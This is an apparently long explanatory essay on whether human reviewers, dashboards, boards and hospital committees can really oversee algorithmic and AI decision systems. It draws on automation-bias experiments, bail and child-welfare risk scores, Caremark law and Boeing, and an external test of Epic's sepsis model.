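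*State v. Loomis* (2016) shows how confused the reasoning can become. In that case, Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, when sentencing. COMPAS appears to be close to a simple linear formula, according to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on algorithms and judges. The court required a written warning about the tool's weaknesses and upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score can improve sentences only if it changes some of them, so there is no reason to use it if it is not allowed to change any.

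Green would make agencies prove in advance that their reviewers can do the job. How much that would achieve depends on what reviewers can do, and researchers have learned a good deal more about this since 2022.

### When the advice is wrong

Some of the earlier evidence came from experiments that Green and Chen published in 2019, in which members of the public used risk scores to help predict the behaviour of criminal defendants. The scores improved their predictions, but participants could not tell which scores to distrust, and they used the advice in racially biased ways. Trained professionals might do better.

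Radiologists can catch some of an AI system's mistakes, and experience helps, but even very experienced radiologists can be misled. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a rating for each image, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

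Errors of omission can be harder to notice, because the text still reads well. *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. Between 13 and 15 of the doctors failed to deal adequately with each error, according to epocrates' digest of the study. On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

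Training in AI is a common remedy, but it does not seem to be enough. *Trust or Verify?* (2025) is the protocol for a randomised trial of automation bias among doctors using ChatGPT-4o for diagnosis, and Qazi and colleagues reported the results later that year. The 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult the model's recommendations or ignore them. Half of the doctors saw only correct recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six cases, of a kind that a trained doctor should be able to identify. Average scores were 84.9% with correct advice and 73.3% with the partly wrong advice. Some of that gap comes from the loss of useful help on three cases, and without a third group that worked unaided, the trial cannot separate this from the harm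 done by the errors.

A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tried to make doctors more selective about which AI recommendations they accepted. It gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of them seriously wrong. One group also saw the model's general accuracy record and, for each case, a traffic light with an accuracy rating. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The improvement is encouraging, but it depended on ratings from three other language models. These gave the doctors a second source of information about where ChatGPT might be wrong, which a general warning to be careful does not provide.

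Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 50 doctors worked through diagnostic cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could have been due to chance. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it. Novices may gain more from AI. In a teaching exercise with 185 second-year medical students, reported in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), AI use was associated with higher diagnostic accuracy.

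### Advice that discriminates

The largest of the newer experiments concerned fairness. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants for a job or a loan 12 times. Their pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had performed in an earlier arithmetic task, or how much that applicant had repaid in a lending game.

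One group decided alone. Another received recommendations from a "fair" machine-learning model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest used a "generic" model that took account of both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told them that relying on this model might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were equally likely to follow either model. Even when a model's recommendation clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, though most would have earned more by always following the model. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore attribute the result to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

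This reluctance didn't protect the applicants. Professionals who decided alone had favoured women. The fair model removed that preference, while the generic model put both women and Italians at a disadvantage. Participants' own preferences influenced decisions as much with either model as without one. A reviewer can reject a great deal of advice and still pass on its bias, depending on which recommendations they reject. In a University of Washington hiring experiment covered by HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, people's choices mirrored the AI's bias. The bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test intended to detect unconscious prejudices.

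The EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the Joint Research Centre's study, concluded that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. But the experiment was a demanding test. Participants earned money for picking strong performers, not for treating applicants fairly, and the generic model was the better predictor, so protecting applicants would have reduced their earnings. Real recruiters may be in a similar position. In follow-up interviews, participants said they represented their employer's perspective and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer instructions on when to override.

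### Checking an answer and believing it more

Reviewers who doubt an AI's answer can question the AI or look things up. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested whether this helps. In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They made a guess, questioned an OpenAI language model freely, and answered again. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Each person's set had exactly three questions that the model initially answered correctly and one that it got wrong.

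Participants got 55% right before their conversation with the model and 71% after it. They would have got 75% by copying the model's initial answer. On the 192 occasions when that answer was wrong, they ended up right 72 times, fewer than a coin toss would have achieved. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. Participants also did not give the right answer on roughly 100 of the 576 occasions when the model was right from the start.

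The half of the participants who had first read the model's arguments for both possible answers were better at resisting its errors, but their overall accuracy was not significantly higher.

In the second study, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half of them also received a GPT-4-generated list of things to check. Those with the list scored 73%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time. Research made both groups more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, would produce this effect.

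Both models are now old, but better models do not make the reviewer's job easier. In the first study, many of the people who caught an error did so by getting the model to contradict itself. Recchia and colleagues expect this to stop working on a model that doesn't contradict itself when it is wrong.

### An hour in a study, a year on the job

Most of these experiments were brief, and participants encountered errors far more often than they would in a system a hospital had reason to keep. Errors affected half of the diagnostic cases in the two automation bias trials, 30% of the later mammograms and a quarter of Recchia and colleagues' questions. Reviewers who meet a mistake once a month may be much less alert. But a ward doctor can examine the patient, ask a colleague or look again in the evening. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*,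 20 trainee doctors judged written descriptions of breast scans instead of the scans themselves. The laboratory figures could therefore be too high or too low for daily practice, and they provide little evidence of how skill and attention change after a year of approving a system's output.

Most evidence about ordinary work comes from what people say they do. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who supervise software agents, AI programs that plan and carry out coding tasks by themselves. Most of the developers work at Microsoft, as do the researchers. The developers settled for oversight that was efficient rather than perfect. Because the agents' code was hard to review, some treated passing automatic tests as a guarantee that it was correct. These were heavy users in a well-resourced industry, and the researchers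 think people in other jobs would struggle more.

Time pressure alone can force reviewers to take shortcuts. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes workshops in which participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's weaknesses or concentrating on borderline cases, which is sensible if the reviewer knows where the weaknesses are.

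### The call screeners of Allegheny County

In one well-documented case, reviewers caught mistakes during their normal work. Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, uses a statistical model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool when someone reports suspected child abuse or neglect. The model uses public records to predict how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years. Staff who screen the calls see the result as a score from 1 to 20 and decide whether the county should investigate.

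For a time, a technical fault fed wrong inputs into the model, so some of the scores screeners saw were wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the screeners' decisions. Screeners were less likely to follow the tool when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had changed their behaviour when the county introduced the tool, so they were not just ignoring it.

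The screeners heard the allegation, which the model did not use, and could look up the family's history in the county's records. If the fault produced a low score for a family with an alarming file, the person reading the file could see the mismatch. The doctor in the invented hospital can't make such a comparison from the screen. The screener's job also existed before the tool, and people still decided whether to investigate. According to county documents that Green quotes, supervisors had "full discretion over call screening decisions". The rule on supervisors' approval made some overrides harder, but it also gave staff a recognised way to make them.

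Green gives this study only half a sentence, but it deserves more because the researchers observed real decisions about families, made by staff who did not know that anyone would later test them on the faulty scores. However, the researchers measured mistakes against the score that the model would have produced with the right inputs. The study therefore shows that people can spot a miscalculation, but not whether they can spot a correctly calculated score that is wrong about the family. Staff also followed some of the wrong scores.

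### Judges who overrule the score

Allegheny's screeners used their discretion well, but discretion can also make decisions worse. American judges often overrule risk scores, typically when deciding on pretrial release. Green found that judges in several jurisdictions frequently rejected recommendations to release defendants, which raised the number in jail. They also tended to be harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score.

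The scores that judges reject are not especially good. Most come from traditional statistical formulas, not machine learning. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review that rated six pretrial tools between 0.64 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. An experienced judge shouldn't find it hard to improve on that.

Most people who sign off on a system's decisions apparently do not catch its mistakes. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a machine-learning model on bail records from New York City and simulated letting it decide whom to release. In the simulation, crime by released defendants fell by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail. The judges in that study had never seen the model, but Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied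 judges who saw a real algorithm's recommendations and could override them. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm in the cases where they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness.

These comparisons are difficult because nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues got around this partly by using courts' near-random assignment of cases to judges. Stricter and more lenient judges see similar defendants, so the people whom only the lenient judges release provide some of the missing outcomes. The studies also measure decisions mainly by how well they prevent missed court dates and new crimes, so the decisions of a judge with other legitimate aims might look worse than they are.

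The exceptional 10% of judges are the most useful part of the result. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi divide what a judge knows into three parts: recorded facts that the algorithm also uses; real information that it lacks, such as signs of remorse; and noise, such as the defendant's demeanour or the judge's own tiredness. An override helps only if the extra information outweighs the noise. Consistent with this, Angelova and colleagues report suggestive evidence that the better judges made more use of relevant private information and reacted less to striking events. A court might therefore gain by finding out who the better judges are, or what they look at, instead of encouraging or discouraging overrides by everyone. However, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see little evidence on when overrides help, and conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

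### When the system is usually right

A reviewer who seems competent can still make an accurate system's decisions worse. Suppose a system is right in 95 of every 100 yes-or-no decisions, and its reviewer overrides half of the errors and only 5% of the correct decisions. The reviewer fixes 2.5 errors per 100 cases but creates 4.75 new ones.

A reviewer does more good than harm only if the share of the system's wrong decisions they override is more than *a*/(1 − *a*) times the share of its right decisions they override, where *a* is the system's accuracy. This factor is 3 at 75% accuracy, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, participants departed from about 38% of the model's wrong answers and 18% of its right ones, a ratio of about 2, when they needed 3.

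This rule treats all errors as equally bad, and they rarely are. A hospital may accept several needless hourly checks to avoid missing one dying patient, so it can let doctors add checks more freely than they remove them. The rule also describes a reviewer's average over all cases. Someone who overrides the system only when they have information it lacks, as the Allegheny screeners could, may easily reach the required ratio.

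Broader research supports this. Recchia and colleagues cite an analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together usually beat both when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person usually made the result worse than the AI's own.

Some regulators have treated a reviewer's constant agreement with a system as a sign that the decision is in effect automated. That is reasonable, but asking reviewers to disagree more often would make decisions worse when the system is accurate. Green argues that officials who trust an algorithm only because they expect people to override it often should improve it or stop using it.

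Case-by-case approval therefore adds little when the system is usually more accurate than the reviewer and both work from the same facts. The organisation has to control the system by testing it across many cases and limiting where it may act. Once the hypothetical hospital had split its dashboard figure by medicine, it could stop using the score for patients on beta-blockers, without needing clinicians to predict better than the model for individual patients.

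Green would have much of this work done before a system is launched. A public agency would write a report on whether the algorithm should be used in the decision. Green would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by the police. For the rest, the answer would depend on how much individual judgement the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is for the stakes involved. Where rules settle the decision and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests, it could do most of the deciding, and too much human involvement might do harm. Where the decision needs judgement and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In the remaining cases, people would also decide alone unless research showed that the algorithm improved their decisions.

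If the agency wanted human reviewers, it would need evidence that they could do the job. Green suggests quick experiments with members of the public, then tests with the practitioners who would use the system, then monitoring after launch. The agency could plant errors in these tests, as the medical researchers did. The report would then need approval from an elected body or through a public consultation. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

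An agency that writes its own justification has an incentive to make it persuasive, and councillors may accept it as auditors accept a file of minutes. Testing a system as a whole also cannot show that one claimant's circumstances are unusual, so someone must still be able to hear that claimant and change the decision. Green's proposal does at least require the agency to find out whether the people overseeing the system catch its mistakes, even though the answer may embarrass the agency. Before launch, the invented hospital would have had to give its doctors a set of patients on beta-blockers with misleadingly low scores and count how many doctors ordered hourly checks.

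## What do dashboards and metrics show, and what do they hide?

Once the risk score is in use, the hypothetical hospital's committee depends on the monthly dashboard, and every figure on it results from choices the committee did not make.

### From the ward to the committee

The hospital wants to know how many patients became gravely ill while nobody was watching them closely. No database records this, so an analyst uses something the hospital does record, such as emergency transfers to intensive care. This leaves out patients whom nurses rescue on the ward and those who die before a transfer. The analyst also decides how early an alert must come to count as a success, combines the month's results from all wards and compares them with the 75% target. The 22 missed patients then appear only as a success rate of 78%, shown in green because it exceeds the target. A manager chooses which figures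 go to the committee and which, if any, go on to the hospital's board.

A board can't read a thousand charts, so somebody has to choose what it sees. But a figure also depends on somebody having made a record. In January 2024, a panel filling an unused exit blew off a Boeing 737 at 15,000 feet because its four bolts were missing. Zurn (2026) recounts in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, a court ruling on the directors' responsibility, that factory workers had taken the bolts out to repair some rivets, had not put them back, and had not recorded the removal. Boeing's directors received regular reports on defects, repairs and record-keeping, but no count of recorded removals could have included this one.

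A board committee also learned that employees filed fewer reports through the company's safety hotline in 2023 than in 2022. The drop could mean that there were fewer hazards or that employees were less willing to report them, and the count alone is not enough to tell which.

### When the stand-in replaces the goal

The best-known example of a misleading stand-in comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that hospitals used to find patients who needed extra care. The algorithm was trained on insurance claims to predict each patient's costs for the coming year, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. It did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients.

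The algorithm selected patients for an extra-care programme by predicting their healthcare costs, but the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care. At the score that automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those the algorithm selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. A dashboard that tracked the accuracy of the cost predictions would not have shown this problem. Doctors had a say in who joined the programme, but they corrected only a small part of the bias. When researchers worked with the manufacturer to predict a mixture of health and cost instead, the bias fell by 84%.

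Cost was a poor stand-in for need from the start, even without manipulation. A good stand-in can also become unreliable once people have a reason to improve the number. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when the authorities use it for control. People usually quote Goodhart's law in a later version by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar argument about social statistics in the 1970s, adding that the pressure distorts the work as well as the number. One of his examples was a scheme in Texarkana that paid contractors by pupils' test scores, where pupils ended up learning the answers to particular test questions.

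If the invented hospital rewarded managers for the score's sensitivity, they could quickly raise it by lowering the alert threshold. The score would then flag more of the patients who deteriorate, but also many more who don't, and nurses would spend the night on needless checks. Reporting false alarms alongside sensitivity would expose this trick. Neither law holds in every case, and a measure can still work as a target if somebody regularly checks it against cases that the people being assessed did not choose.

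### Averages, missing outcomes and unanswered alerts

The hospital's overall figure already hides how the score performs for patients on beta-blockers, and it could hide even worse performance in another group. If that group made up a sixth of the patients who deteriorate, the score could miss all of them and still meet the 75% target, as long as its sensitivity was 90% for everyone else.

The obvious remedy is to split the figure, as the hospital could do by medicine, but this makes false alarms more likely. Suppose the hospital divides its 100 deteriorating patients into twenty groups of five, and the score is 90% sensitive in every group. At least one group would still fall below 75% by chance in about four months out of five. A committee that sees a meaningless red square most months will learn to ignore red squares. Pooling several months of data would steady the figures, but a real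 fault would then go unnoticed for longer.

Outcomes may also arrive late or never. A bank, for example, doesn't learn whether the loan applicants it turned away would have repaid. In a hospital, a successful alert can be recorded as a mistake. If an alert leads a nurse to find an infection early and antibiotics work, the patient never reaches intensive care, and the dashboard counts a false alarm. Measured accuracy depends heavily on which outcomes are counted and when, and the vendor and outside testers of one widely used sepsis model have published very different accuracy figures.

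Even an accurate, timely figure is useful only if someone acts on it. In 2012, the JPMorgan unit behind the "London Whale" trades breached its risk limits hundreds of times and kept trading as its losses grew. When a warning goes to six people, each can reasonably assume that another is dealing with it.

### Reading an agreement rate

An organisation can easily report its reviewers' agreement rate, because the number needs no outcome data, and it looks like a measure of supervision.

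Suppose the system errs in a share *e* of cases, and the reviewer catches a share *d* of the errors and wrongly overrides a share *f* of the correct outputs. The reviewer then agrees with the correct outputs left alone plus the errors missed:

agreement rate = (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) + *e*(1 − *d*)

Take a system that is wrong 2% of the time and a very good reviewer who catches 90% of the errors and overrides only 1% of the correct outputs. The agreement rate is 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.10, or about 97.2%. Now replace this person with one who overrides 2.8% of cases at random, without reading them. The agreement rate is the same. For 10,000 yes-or-no decisions, the results are very different:

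| Reviewer | Agreement rate | System errors that survive | Correct outputs overturned | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 97.2% | 20 | 98 | 118 |
| Random | 97.2% | about 194 | about 272 | about 470 |
| Approves everything | 100% | 200 | 0 | 200 |

The random reviewer produces more than twice as many wrong decisions as a reviewer who approves everything. A board that took some disagreement as a sign of healthy scepticism would still prefer the random reviewer.

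A steady agreement rate can also hide a rise in missed errors. If the system's error rate doubled to 4% while the share of errors a tiring reviewer caught fell from 90% to about 46%, agreement would stay at 97.2%, but the number of errors getting through would rise from 20 to about 218.

The agreement rate does put an upper limit on the share of errors that reviewers catch. They cannot catch more errors than they make overrides, so *d* can be no higher than the override rate divided by *e*. If a separate audit finds that the system is wrong 2% of the time and reviewers override it 0.5% of the time, they are catching at most a quarter of its errors. If they agree with it 100% of the time, they are catching none. A high agreement rate can therefore prove that review is failing, if the board knows the system's error rate from another source, but no agreement rate can prove that review is working.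 A sudden change in the rate is a reason to investigate, though it could come from the system, the reviewers or the cases.

To tell the careful reviewer from the random one, the board needs someone to work out the right answer in a sample of cases. About 65% of the careful reviewer's overrides would be justified, against 2% of the random reviewer's. In a sample of 500 approved cases from each, the careful reviewer would have missed about one error and the random reviewer about ten. The board could also plant known errors and check whether reviewers catch them. Boeing has done something similar on its assembly lines, hiding debris on aircraft under a programme called Gold Coin to see whether inspectors find it.

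### Boards take on AI

More boards now have a committee that would receive such figures. *2025 Proxy Season Review* (Smith and Nashed, 2025), an analysis from the accounting firm EY, found that the number of S&P 500 companies disclosing a board committee responsible for AI more than tripled in 2025. It doesn't give the count, so the increase may have started from a very low base. Another EY analysis, *Cyber and AI Oversight Disclosures* (Niemann, 2025), found that about 40% of Fortune 100 companies, which are generally larger, had such a committee, up from 11% a year earlier.

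Other counts vary widely. ISS, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote, found in *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) that 8% of 3,048 American companies disclosed board oversight of AI. Wenger (2026), in *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses*, put the figure at 54% for the S&P 100, with 28% disclosing both board oversight and an AI policy. Castro, Çelikmen and colleagues (2026) report in *2026 Proxy Season Global Trends* that about seven in ten large European companies have board oversight of AI. Larger companies disclose more, and the analysts do not all count the same thing.

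These studies all count statements in documents written for shareholders. Boards usually assign AI oversight to the audit committee, which already handles the accounts and often cybersecurity. Niemann found that other committees, such as technology committees, tend to describe their AI work more fully and more often have it written into their charters. Wenger examined three companies more closely on six criteria: board oversight, directors' AI skills, directors' training, an AI policy, discussion of AI risks and shareholder proposals about AI. Lockheed Martin did best, with what Wenger called exceptional disclosure. A company could do well on all six criteria even if its board had never changed or stopped an AI system.

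The evidence on what directors know has the same limitation. EY's *Seven questions boards should ask after the 2026 proxy season* (2026) reports that 37% of S&P 500 companies cite AI experience for at least one director, up from 11% in 2022, but that only 5% of all directors have such experience to cite. This experience ranges from building AI software to completing a certificate in AI ethics. Niemann also found that most of the Fortune 100 companies that added AI to a director's biography in the past year did so for someone already on the board. Some of those directors had probably learned something new. But investors have been asking for AI expertise, and rewriting a biography is the easiest way to satisfy them, much as Campbell would have predicted. None of these surveys tested whether directors could interpret a sensitivity figure.

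### How little the law asks of directors

Delaware law governs many of the largest American companies, and its standard for board oversight comes from *In re Caremark Intern, Inc. Derivative Litigation*, a 1996 decision of the Delaware Court of Chancery. Caremark was a health care company that paid heavy penalties over its payments to doctors, and shareholders argued that the directors should have prevented the violations. The court held that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a reporting system they consider adequate. They are liable only for a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, such as an "utter failure" to attempt to set up a reporting system.

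The court openly judged process over substance. Even if a judge thinks a board's decision was stupid or egregious, the directors are not liable if they reached it by a rational process or in good faith. The court reasoned that judges and juries are badly placed to second-guess business decisions, and that a harsher rule would discourage capable people from joining boards.

At Boeing, plentiful safety reporting to the board did not prevent another accident. After two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the company settled a shareholder lawsuit by agreeing to reforms that included a board committee on aerospace safety. The committee consisted of independent directors with relevant expertise and met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The full board discussed safety at every meeting. A fuselage panel still blew off a Boeing plane in flight, and shareholders sued again,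 citing dozens of warnings in the board's own papers.

Zurn dismissed the claim in August 2026. Directors meet their baseline duty if they "try" to set up and attend to a reasonable monitoring system, and the reports showed that these directors had. Yim, Cohen and colleagues note in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* that the 2022 and 2023 compliance reports had described years of failures in certifying manufacturing steps and recording the removal of parts. Management had told the board how it was addressing these failures, but there was little improvement. The court did not regard the reports as a warning that required the board to act.

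A good argument for the ruling is that managers would put fewer problems in board papers if each one could later count as evidence of disloyalty. The directors had also not only read the board papers but agreed to slow production for the sake of quality, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (Larkin, Bookout and Bannon, 2026). The court was deciding whether shareholders could pursue the directors on the company's behalf, a much narrower question than whether Boeing's oversight worked.

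Claims do better when the oversight system is missing or the board knowingly lets a violation continue. Bonadurer's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case* reports that in 2025 the same court allowed most of a claim against former leaders of the drug company Teligent to proceed. The plaintiffs alleged that these leaders had failed to set up and maintain systems for overseeing compliance with drug regulations. In another 2025 case, the board of Regions Bank allegedly took a year and a half to end an illegal practice while it planned how to replace the revenue. Such claims rarely get far, and the court's first Caremark trial ended only in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026).

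No Delaware court had ruled on a Caremark claim about AI by mid-May 2026, according to Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026), in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*. If the courts apply the existing standard, directors will have a strong legal reason to set up AI reporting and a much weaker one to make sure the reporting changes anything. They would be at greatest risk of liability if they knew a system was breaking the law. A system that is lawful but often wrong would probably count as a business risk, and courts defer to boards on business risks.

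Regulators, as well as Delaware's courts, act as a check on companies. Within hours of the Boeing accident, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded 171 aircraft. It later capped production of the 737 MAX at 38 a month and refused to lift the cap until it was satisfied with the company's plans. It could do this without proving that any director had acted in bad faith.

### Is the system still doing the same job?

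A board can receive accurate figures about a system that no longer does what the board approved. *Board Oversight of AI* (Erpenbach, 2026) proposes to remedy this with "functional continuity review", a periodic check that a system still influences the same decision, carries the same risk and falls under the same duty as when the organisation approved it.

A system's role can change in several ways. Staff may begin to defer to a tool that was supposed to advise them, so its advice becomes the decision. They may start to rank or screen documents with a model bought to summarise them. Or the vendor may update the model while the approval on file still refers to the old version.

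Suppose a bed manager at the invented hospital finds the risk score useful for deciding which patients can leave intensive care. The software is the same, and the dashboard still shows 78% for ward patients, but nobody has tested the score on patients just coming off a ventilator. This differs from drift because the dashboard figure could still be accurate for the score's original use.

Erpenbach suggests that boards treat significant updates, changes of vendor and new connections to other software as possible reasons to reopen an approval. At each review, the board should ask what the system is doing now and who relies on it, and record whether its role is still the approved one. The proposal comes from a short essay, which gives no evidence that any board has tried it. The essay also does not specify who decides whether a change is significant, which matters when vendors update their models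 often. A yearly form with a box marked "role unchanged" could become as meaningless as the hospital's "score reviewed". The review would work better if the reviewer went to the wards and asked the bed manager how the system is used.

### Tying a number to an action

A metric becomes part of control when the organisation has set a threshold in advance, named a person who must respond and decided what that person will do. In June 2023, Boeing's safety committee read in a presentation that rework, the repair of earlier defects, had increased by 2.4% since 2022. The presentation also listed planned improvements, such as a continued focus on training. This plan may be sensible, but it is weaker than a rule to stop the production line when rework reaches a set level.

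The invented hospital could write such a rule for its score. If the score flags fewer than 15 of the 20 patients on a common medicine who deteriorate in a month, the safety officer must have doctors examine everyone on that medicine more closely from the same day. Only the officer, not the operations director who bought the score, can lift the order. If the score's sensitivity for those patients really is 90%, chance would trigger the rule about once every seven years for each medicine. For patients on beta-blockers, the sensitivity is 30%, so the rule would almost certainly trigger in the first month.

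The hospital has to choose the threshold before it sees the result, because afterwards someone will always have a reason to wait for another month's data. The board can check on this arrangement without understanding the model. It can ask when the score last crossed the threshold, who responded and what happened to the patients.

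## What do hospital AI committees check, and what escapes them?

Many real hospitals have a committee like the invented hospital's. In 2024, 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI through their electronic health records, according to Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a federal brief based on an American Hospital Association survey. The term covers any machine learning model or older statistical formula that classifies patients or gives each one a risk score. About nine in ten of these hospitals used it to predict inpatient outcomes, such as falls.

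### What the survey counts

The survey asked what share of these models someone had evaluated using data from the hospital or its parent health system.

| Type of check, 2024 | Hospitals that checked any models | Hospitals that checked all or most |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% |

A hospital counts towards the middle column if it has checked at least one model, so it may have tested a tool that predicts missed appointments but not the one that predicts which patients will become gravely ill.

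Two estimates of how many US hospitals evaluated their AI and predictive models for accuracy in 2023 differ mainly because only one counts hospitals that evaluated just some or a few of their models. Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025), in *Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals*, reported that 61% of hospitals with such models had evaluated them for accuracy. Chang and colleagues reported 80%, which combines 63% that had evaluated all or most of their models and 17% that had evaluated only some or a few. Without that 17%, the estimates differ by two points, which could come from how each team handled incomplete answers.

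The share of hospitals that had evaluated all or most of their models rose between 2023 and 2024, from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias. The share for accuracy did not rise among hospitals outside larger systems. It was only 41% in 2024, compared with 76% among hospitals that belonged to a system.

One person answered for each hospital, typically the chief information officer. In 55% of hospitals, a senior executive such as the chief information officer was among those accountable for evaluating the models, so many respondents were probably assessing their own work. Some respondents lacked basic information about the evaluations. Fifteen percent did not know whether their hospital had evaluated its models for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether it had evaluated them for bias.

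Only 51% of hospitals responded to the survey. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to make the sample resemble American hospitals in size, ownership and region, but hospitals with weak oversight may have been less willing to respond, and weighting cannot correct for that. If the hospitals that didn't respond were half as likely to check their models as those that did, the 82% would fall to about 62%.

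A truthful "yes" also reveals little about the check. The invented hospital could say that it evaluates its risk score after launch, because its dashboard compares the scores with what happened to its own patients. It would have more trouble with the question about bias, which mentions comparing error rates between patients with different conditions. That is close to the comparison that would have exposed the problem with beta-blockers.

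In the survey, 66% of hospitals said a committee or task force for predictive AI was accountable for evaluating the models, 60% named department heads and 41% named IT staff. Several bodies shared the job in 74% of hospitals, and a quarter named four bodies. Chang and colleagues compare this to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each provide a line of defence. The shared responsibility could also be an example of the fragmented authority that Frimpong describes. The survey had no question about who could switch a model off, so its results fit either description.

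### A sepsis model at hundreds of hospitals

A hospital can test a model on its own patients and still get a misleading result. The best-documented example concerns sepsis, a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. About a third of patients who die in American hospitals have sepsis, and early treatment saves lives.

More than half of American hospitals use health record software from Epic Systems. In 2018, Epic released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 several times an hour. The model was a form of logistic regression, a conventional statistical formula, which Epic had fitted to records from three health care organisations. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it,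 so 0.5 is no better than chance.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospitals and found an area under the curve of 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, or two thirds. It raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, 18% of the total, and only about 12% of those patients had sepsis.

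Epic objected in a statement quoted by TechTarget. A spokesperson said the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before launch and had chosen a threshold that flags many patients. The spokesperson added that customers could see the full formula, and that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

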